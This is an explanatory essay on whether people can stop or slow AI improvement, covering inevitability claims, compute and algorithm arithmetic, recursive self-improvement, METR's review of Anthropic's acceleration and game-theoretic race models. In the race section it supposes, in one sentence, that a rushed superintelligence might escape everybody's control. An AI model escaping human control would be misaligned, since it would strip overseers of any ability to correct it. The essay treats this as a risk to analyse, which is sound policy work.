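# Can people stop AI from improving? Refusal, mediation, slowdown and faster human learning

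## The claim that AI will improve whatever people choose

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming, reading medical images or planning. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general systems, called frontier models. Chinese developers are some months behind. Each generation of these models has been able to do more than the last. Many people, including some who run the companies, believe this will continue whatever anyone decides.

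In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, told The Economist that he saw "inexorable progress" in AI and robots and could not stop it even if he wanted to, according to Nairametrics's *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). Six months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagreed about how soon AI would match human abilities in general. But ZDNet Korea's *"AI, 이미 통제 범위 벗어났다"* (2026) reports that they agreed that deliberately slowing development was hardly realistic, because a side that slowed alone would fall behind.

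Many people reject this claim. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) that data centres became a core issue for many American voters in the November 2026 elections, and that lawmakers in Washington and many states are drafting rules for AI. More than 1,000 employees of major AI firms also asked for a mechanism to slow development in a July petition, according to the Khaleej Times article *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026).

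### Improvement and adoption; halting, slowing and redirecting

AI improves when the most capable AI systems become able to do more. This is different from adoption, which is the spread of systems that already exist. A hospital that buys an image-reading program adds to adoption but does not improve AI. A laboratory that trains a model to find software flaws that no earlier model could find has improved AI, even if it never releases the model.

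Public discussion often conflates adopting AI with improving it. At the Cisco AI Summit in early 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that companies slow to take on "AI workers" would be at a huge disadvantage. He also predicted a "subjective 10x improvement" in the models within the year, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Sam Altman warns firms not to fall behind on AI* (2026). The prediction is about the work of laboratories, but the warning is about customers and could be true even if models stopped improving.

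Some critics of inevitability have likewise shown only that people can reverse a technology's adoption, not that they can stop it from improving. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, disputes the idea that firms, universities and armies have no choice but to adopt AI. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), he points out that smartphones once looked equally unavoidable, until evidence of harm to teenagers led American school districts to ban them. "What seemed fixed turned out to be alterable," he writes. But the bans changed only where children could use phones, and phones kept improving. Adoption does affect improvement, since sales help pay for research, but a ban in one setting may reduce that funding very little.

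People who want less AI improvement can want to halt it, slow it or redirect it. Redirecting it means changing which abilities improve, for instance by moving effort from models that break into computers to models that predict the structure of proteins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slower pace, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, thought the change would be slight and compared it to a car slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195 (Asianet Newsable, *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026).

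These distinctions matter because a good argument against one aim may not work against another. Regulators slow the arrival of new medicines every year without halting pharmaceutical research. As jodi7768 remarks in *The inevitability fetish*, we can't infer what shape something will take from knowing that it is inevitable. Someone who thinks a halt is impossible can therefore still favor redirection.

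### Three versions of the claim

Taken literally, Musk's "inexorable progress" means that improvement is technically unstoppable and that no choice people make, alone or together, would end it. People who make this claim usually cite the regularity of the trends. The number of transistors on a chip has risen exponentially for decades (Moore's law), and scaling laws now let developers predict how a model's errors will fall as they make it larger. But these trends were all measured while companies kept paying for factories, electricity and researchers. To support the claim, someone would have to show that improvement continues after people withdraw these things.

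AI that helps to build AI might bring the world closer to a point where AI improves whatever people choose. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI itself, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This faster work still runs on machines that people buy and power. George Kurtz of the security firm CrowdStrike said in September that "the genie's out of the bottle", but he was talking about models already in circulation, some of which anyone can download. Nobody can recall those models, but a copy on someone's hard disk does not become more capable on its own.

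A more modest version of the claim is that improvement could stop, but competition makes stopping irrational for each party. Munster had this in mind when he cited the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Assessing this version requires evidence about how much a company or country would lose by stopping first, how quickly others would overtake it, and whether it would accept a stop that bound everyone. Trends in computing provide little evidence on these questions. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, the argument rules out only stopping alone, because all the players have a reason to want an enforceable agreement.

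The remaining claim is a political forecast that no agreement to stop is likely in practice. Plenty of evidence supported it in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* adds that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

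This kind of evidence can change within months, though. Altman told Time magazine that it was "a good time to slow down" and hinted that the leading laboratories were close to a pact. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of a pause. It should still change a forecast slightly, although it is irrelevant to the technical version of the claim.

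None of this shows that nobody can stop AI from improving, even if nobody will. Every city could close all its roads next year, though none will. When Shady Khattab, a sales director at the software company Suse, told Khaleej Times that "None of them will stop innovation", he was predicting what executives would choose to do. When Musk said "I couldn't", he was describing only his own power. Both remarks may be true even if some larger group, such as the governments with data centres on their territory, could halt improvement but doesn't.

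The forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A government that expects its rival to continue has a reason to continue itself. Similarly, jodi7768 argues that investors put up billions because they believe AI's advance is certain, and that without this money companies could not obtain the data, computing power and energy the advance depends on. If so, AI improves partly because investors are confident that it will, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would improve regardless.

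### Technological determinism and its critics

Scholars call the general form of this claim technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that several writers between the 1960s and the 1980s treated technology almost as an agent. Langdon Winner wrote about its autonomy. Lewis Mumford described "the Machine", in which people serve as cogs, and Jacques Ellul thought that people do choose, but under pressure to choose whatever works best.

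A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about. They found that technology did not develop on its own. People with interests and rival visions shaped it, and hit many dead ends. Early on, nobody could have known what the bicycle would end up looking like. For these scholars, determinism was a mistake that no serious person made, and the word survived mainly as a term of criticism.

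Dafoe thinks they dismissed too much. Close study of decisions can explain why the bicycle has its shape, but it explains poorly why transport has kept getting faster or why transistor counts have followed such a straight line. He attributes these trends to competition, arguing that technology only opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and gains an economic or military advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

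Dafoe's theory is a general form of the incentive version of the claim, and it does not support the technical version. The pressure he describes exists only where the technology gives a real advantage and nothing restrains rivals from using it against one another. AI plausibly meets the first condition, but the dispute is over whether it must always meet the second, and the theory cannot settle that in advance.

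Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the worry that people who adopt harmful technologies can excuse themselves by saying that competition left them no choice. Dafoe acknowledged a related criticism, that talk of AI as a foregone conclusion "deprives citizens of agency" to imagine something else. He answered that reformers with a naive picture of what is possible will spend their effort where the system fully offsets it, and that they should look for places where effort has a lasting effect. This is sound advice, and it assumes that such places exist. Dafoe evidently believes they do, since he also told 80,000 Hours that much depends, at pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of a few individuals, and that he joined DeepMind to advise some of them.

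Other critics criticize the rhetoric. L. M. Sacasas, who writes the newsletter The Convivial Society, holds that "All assertions of inevitability have agendas." He argues that such claims give technology companies cover, weaken resistance and persuade consumers that the future on offer is necessary even if they do not want it. Eisikovits likewise advises readers to notice who is making the claim, since AI companies make their money from adoption. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute it. Dafoe was working on his version as an academic in the early 2010s, well before he worked for an AI company.

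jodi7768 makes a more useful cut, between "you can't stop it", "you should not stop it" and "make it as fast as you can". Nobody can stop death, but people postpone it all the same, and hardly anyone concludes that there ought to be more of it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei put the first two together in a single sentence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

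However, the same essay starts from the premise that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Since this implies that a single company can stop, his "infeasible" must refer to the whole field, and his reasons are rivalry and politics. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed. The two men disagree about what governments might accept and the downsides of a pause, but neither argues that AI would go on improving if everyone stopped working on it.

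### Four responses and four questions

Proposals for dealing with AI's improvement are of roughly four kinds, and real measures often mix them.

Refusal means declining to build, use, fund, staff or supply AI. A parent who buys a child a flip phone instead of a smartphone is refusing on a small scale. So is a town council that turns away a data centre, though its refusal may affect AI more.

Mediation lets AI development continue but puts people, tests and rules between AI and its effects, with the power to set conditions. A pharmacist mediates access to medicine in this way by refusing to hand over a drug without a prescription. Musk called progress inexorable, but in the same interview he proposed a form of mediation in which competitors would get one to two weeks to examine each new model before its release. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, much as bank supervisors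 sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the rate of development, up to a temporary or indefinite pause. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its latest model from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by then, which adds an element of mediation.

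Accelerated human learning aims to increase people's knowledge and skill faster, chiefly by having them learn from AI systems, and does not try to change how fast AI improves. A student who works through algebra with an AI tutor has learned from it if she can later solve such problems unaided, but not if she only copies out its answers. Since the purpose is to narrow the gap between people and AI, this response could in principle succeed without slowing AI's improvement.

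How much any of these can do depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Which input to improvement does it cut?** Developers need chips, electricity, data, money and researchers. A response that removes none of them may still do good, but it will not slow AI down.
2. **Who must take part?** One person can give up chatbots without asking anybody. A halt to improvement everywhere needs every developer capable of advancing the frontier, or the governments and suppliers on which those developers depend.
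3. **What do the non-participants do?** They might follow the example, carry on as before, or speed up and hire the people whom the others let go. The argument from competition depends almost entirely on this answer.
4. **How long can it last?** Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

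## What makes AI improve, and what continues when one input is cut

Developers improve AI using chips, electricity, algorithms, data, money, human researchers and, increasingly, AI systems that do research. Cutting off one of these inputs leaves the others in place, so the size of the slowdown depends on what the others can achieve without that input.

### The inputs and who controls them

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gathers public estimates of how fast most of these inputs are growing. The table gives the main estimates, along with revenue figures that Todd broke down by year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

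| Input | Recent growth | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | World AI computing capacity: about 3.3x a year. Computation used to train notable models: 4–5x a year since 2010 | Chip designers and manufacturers; governments that license exports |
| Electric power | Rises with the number of chips, but more slowly, because newer chips do more per watt | Utilities, grid operators, local governments |
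| Algorithms | Efficiency of pretraining: about 3x a year. All stages of training: 3.5x to 10x | Researchers, and companies that keep methods secret |
| Data | Hardly any public estimates | Publishers, users, firms that sell training data |
| Money | Frontier companies' revenue: 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, 8x annualised in part of 2026 | Investors and customers |
| Human researchers | Total staff at frontier companies: 2–3x a year | The researchers themselves |
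| AI systems doing research | No overall figure. At OpenAI, the share of research computing spent on internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months | The companies that own the models and chips |

Chips are the easiest input to withhold because few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. Many more people have a say over the supply of electricity. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

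Only a small part of a developer's research computing goes into finished models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A rule that restricted only large training runs could leave most of this work unaffected.

Algorithms, meaning the whole recipe for turning data and computation into a model, are much harder to take away. Better recipes need less computation. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700. A company can keep a new recipe secret, but its researchers still know it when they change jobs, and nobody can make a published paper secret again.

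Data is hard to separate from algorithms. Pretraining uses enormous quantities of text, and later stages use problems that experts write or that a computer can mark. Choosing better text makes training more efficient, and this gain is often measured as algorithmic progress. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

Money buys all the other inputs. Frontier companies' revenue has grown quickly, but outside investment still pays for most of their spending, so their budgets depend heavily on what investors expect. Researchers' pay is also a large expense, at about a third of the cost of training a model according to one 2024 estimate.

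### The arithmetic of a freeze

A simple formula combines the two inputs that researchers have measured best:

**effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Suppose physical compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. If governments froze physical compute at today's level and researchers carried on as before, effective compute would still grow 3x a year, or 243x over five years.

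We compare the two rates on a logarithmic scale because measured ability has risen by roughly equal amounts each time effective compute has multiplied by the same factor. On that scale, the new rate is ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41% of the old one. Five years under the freeze would therefore bring about as much progress as two years bring now.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. If compute grew 15x a year, the index would rise by about 18 points annually, slightly more than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. If compute grew 3x a year, the index would rise by about 7 points annually.

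These results are sensitive to the efficiency estimate. If all stages of training together become 10x more efficient each year, the highest estimate in the table, freezing compute would leave 59% of the former rate of improvement. In the original example, freezing algorithms instead would also leave 59%, because compute would still grow 5x a year. By this arithmetic, freezing either input slows improvement substantially, but improvement stops only if both are frozen.

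### Do algorithms improve without more computing?

The arithmetic depends on researchers finding efficiency gains at the same rate after compute stops growing. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate how much models have improved, subtract what extra computation explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. If a new method works well only in very large models, this procedure counts the gains as algorithmic even though they also depended on having more chips.

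Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how often this happens. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed recent innovations one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half the computation. Together, all the tested innovations made training only 7.9 times more efficient than training an LSTM, an older type of network.

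They next compared designs at several sizes. The largest historical gain came from replacing the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8x at one level of accuracy to 29x at a more demanding one. They extrapolated that it would be about 350x at 2023 training budgets. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data also mattered more in large models. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

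If future gains are like this, a freeze on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's group for progress of about 1.5x a year in small models and 2.5x at the frontier. If a freeze cut efficiency growth from 3x a year to 1.5x, the overall rate would fall to about 15% of its former level instead of 41%, and five years would bring a 7.6-fold gain instead of 243-fold. But the 1.5x figure describes small models in the past, so it is only a rough guide to a frozen frontier.

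Researchers without growing compute might also never discover methods that only help at large scale, because these methods may look unimpressive or even harmful in small tests.

However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while frontier models have many billions, so the 350x figure depends on extending a trend far beyond the tested range. Gundlach and colleagues also left out innovations after 2023, including most of the recent work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

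Cunningham and colleagues also object that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have ever more chips. If researchers expected a permanent limit, they would look for methods that made better use of fixed computation, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from past data how well this would work, because the frontier companies have never faced such a limit.

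Proposals for a halt go beyond controlling chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would combine limits on training with restrictions on research, because models of a given size could otherwise keep becoming more capable. This seems right even if Gundlach's group is correct, since small yearly gains would still add up over a pause of decades.

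### What continues when training stops

A halt to training would also leave existing models in use. People already have some models' weights, the numbers that training produces, on their own machines, so no agreement could easily make the world's AI less capable than those models. People can also build better systems around a model without changing the model itself.

One way to improve AI is to add tools. A language model that can search documents, run programs and check its own results can complete tasks it would fail if it had to answer at once. Programmers can write such tools without changing the model, and the best ones may appear long after training ends.

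Another way is to use more computation when running the model. Developers now build "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost far more to run. Part of that gain came from additional training, so people using an older model would not get all of it. Once a model has learned to reason, though, its owner can give it more time or run many attempts in parallel.

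We can roughly estimate how much this helps research. Cunningham and colleagues measure a company's AI workforce as the number of copies it runs, adjusted for their ability. On the older estimates they use, one point on the Epoch index is equivalent to running about 16% to 35% more copies. A company that stopped training but doubled its copies would therefore gain as much as from a model two to five points better. That gain is useful, but each further gain of the same size requires doubling the chips again.

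The effect of a stop depends on whether it covers training runs or chips. If factories go on making chips during a ban on training, companies can use the new chips to run existing models more intensively. They can also save the chips for a larger training run when the ban ends.

### Could AI research by AI sustain itself?

The arithmetic so far is based on a steady supply of research. AI systems may increase that supply by writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas. Better AI would then find better algorithms, which would produce better AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. If the loop were strong enough, freezing the number of human researchers or chips would not stop progress from speeding up.

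Cunningham and colleagues set out what "strong enough" means. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. In a simplified form, their condition multiplies three quantities:

**return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to efficiency > 1**

The return to research is the ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is taken to be 1. The response of ability to efficiency is taken to be the 6.5 index points mentioned above. Each additional point on the index must then make AI research more productive by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

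In a survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the models had gained about 16 points. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.6, so each round of improvement would contribute too little to the next to keep progress accelerating. The real figure may well be lower, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and because research also depends on experiments that faster coding does not shorten.

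A separate experiment at METR supports this caution. Researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The estimate of the agents' returns came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about newer models or other kinds of research.

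Even a strong feedback loop could run out of improvements to make. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, AI can at most double the software's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training that are easy to check, after which further gains depend on progress in the rest.

But an average over the past can hide a recent change. They stress that the return has probably been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that speed alone is a poor guide. In its model, the important threshold is the point where feedback starts to grow faster than the difficulty of further progress. A developer could cross that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress very fast without crossing it.

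### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It examined results for unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

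The public version of the report focuses on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, the researchers estimated that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although they thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If both central guesses are right, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. A ban on using AI for AI research would then undo most of the recent acceleration, but progress would continue at least at the earlier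 pace.

The result depends considerably on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also used unreleased models, which the public cannot test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 without the newest of these models.

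The index may be misleading. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the tests. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace since then look like an acceleration.

Other measures from Anthropic point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. The company reported that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, since engineers may now write code they would once have considered not worth the effort. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they had given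 for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing (METR, 2026). Still, the answers show how much depends on the latest models. If productivity really doubled between those two models, the return would exceed Cunningham's 15% threshold unless the newer model scored at least 4.5 points higher on the index.

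Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Partway through METR's review, the company withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models and making them safe.

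Anthropic has some reason both to advertise and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. In August it published a document saying that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

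People drew different conclusions from the November findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR found that AI was mostly assisting human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic was also adding compute throughout. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up a company with growing resources, but weak evidence of how fast the same company would progress if its supply of chips stopped growing.

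### Could improvement slow by itself?

Some of the inputs cannot keep growing at their present rates. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year while the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3x, the share of capacity each of these runs uses would rise about eightfold in five years. Companies can train for longer or build chips faster for a while, but eventually growth in training computation has to slow towards the growth rate of total capacity.

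Costs may slow improvement earlier. The companies depend on investors who expect future profits, and spending that multiplies each year must at some point outgrow what the economy can finance. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility of running "out of GDP". Electricity could also be a limit, since a planned data centre is worth little without a grid connection. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, any of these limits would slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in computing power.

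METR saw no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. A shortage could also slow growth without stopping it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect gradual progress for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that the outside world sets "speed limits". Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, have to learn from real journeys, which they can't rush without endangering people. Hospitals, courts and other institutions also change their habits slowly, however well a model performs on tests. On this view, a jump in laboratory scores need not suddenly change what AI does in the world.

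The AI Futures Project replied that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the decisive acceleration happens inside one company, where AI systems work on software and get results from computers. Hospitals that are slow to adopt AI would not delay that work, although slow sales could eventually reduce its funding.

Both sides could be right about different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that matter to most of the economy. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow abilities in the near term. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so it is stronger evidence for the AI Futures Project's view of research inside companies than against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the world outside them.

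## Why rivals keep going, and when they have stopped

Many of the people who could withhold what AI needs to improve say that doing so alone would only give someone else the lead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that each company or country can slow its own work but not that of the others.

People usually see the stakes as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as a typical defender of racing, then disputes his conclusion.

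### "If we stop, someone else will build it"

To count against stopping, this remark needs four premises:

1. A rival is able to build the same thing.
2. The rival will carry on if we stop.
3. It would be worse for us if the rival built it than if we did.
4. No agreement could stop us both.

The leading American companies can match one another. In 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Release dates show only roughly when each company had its model, since companies use new models internally before they sell them. Still, if one of the three had stopped that autumn, its customers could have found a comparable model within weeks.

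China is further behind. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones. Both estimates are based on test scores, and the gaps may have grown since then if AI is now speeding up research at the leading companies.

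We can also use these leads to estimate how long a stop would delay the frontier. If every American developer stopped and the Chinese developers carried on at their old pace, the frontier would stand still for about seven months, until they caught up. It might take longer, because followers learn from the leaders' papers and products. If only one American company stopped, someone else would still build the same systems, perhaps a few weeks later.

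Whether a rival would carry on is less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although many Americans talk as if the race had begun. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In autumn 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). This is one company's plan, not a national programme, but it makes it hard to believe that all Chinese developers would stop just because the Americans had.

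A rival's choices may also depend on ours. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the usual argument for racing on the grounds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, a government can't treat its rival's speed as fixed when it chooses its own.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this some support. In the experiment, 338 people played a race game in pairs. Each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback at the end. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind.

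The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each person's general taste for risk to matter. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but an AI disaster might hurt everyone. The results are therefore better evidence about how people react to a rival than about how much danger a government would accept.

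Whether a rival's AI would be worse than our own depends on the danger. Who builds it first matters very much if a hostile government might use obedient AI to dominate other countries, but much less if nobody can control the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing also undermine the case for it. A government would race because it believed that superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage and because it cared above all about survival. But a rival with the same beliefs might start a war to avoid losing, and a rushed superintelligence might escape everybody's control.

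### The cost of stopping alone

Companies have also signed contracts that make stopping expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of the agreements run for years, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

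That conclusion is too strong. Money a company has already spent is gone whether or not it stops training, so only future payments should affect its choice. A company that stops training can also use its chips to run its existing models, so the contracts need not ruin it as long as customers want those models.

Customers may not want a company's existing models for long if competitors keep releasing better ones, so a company that stopped alone could lose the revenue it needed to pay for its chips. If all the companies stopped together, none would lose customers to a rival with a better model, though their investors would still suffer because they paid for growth. Chip contracts are therefore a much stronger reason against stopping alone than against an agreement that binds everyone.

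### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Whether an agreement could last depends on what each party gains by breaking it. Game theorists study this by listing what each player receives for every combination of choices. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) does this for two players, who can each start recursive self-improvement or hold back. Starting is worth 1 to the player who starts and nothing to the other. Each project also causes expected damage *r* to both players.

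If *r* is 0.75 and the damage from two projects adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25 |
| **A builds** | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 0.25 more by building, whatever the other does, so both end up with −0.5 instead of 0. A promise to hold back is worth little, since each player would gain by breaking it even if the other kept it. But the players could agree to an enforceable fine for building, and any fine above 0.25 would make holding back the better choice for both.

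The dilemma disappears if the damage is much smaller or larger. At *r* = 0.25, both players get 0.5 when both build, so they have no reason to want an agreement. At *r* = 1.5, building costs a player more than it earns, so neither would build even if the other did. This version of the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are therefore making a fairly specific claim about the size of the danger.

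### The race as an assurance game

Conitzer then drops the assumption that damage adds up. Perhaps recursive self-improvement either ends in disaster or doesn't, whoever starts it, so that two projects are no more dangerous than one. With *r* at 1.5, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| **A builds** | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

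If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too. If B builds, A may as well build, because the danger is there anyway and A can at least get the benefit. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both players hold back and one where both build.

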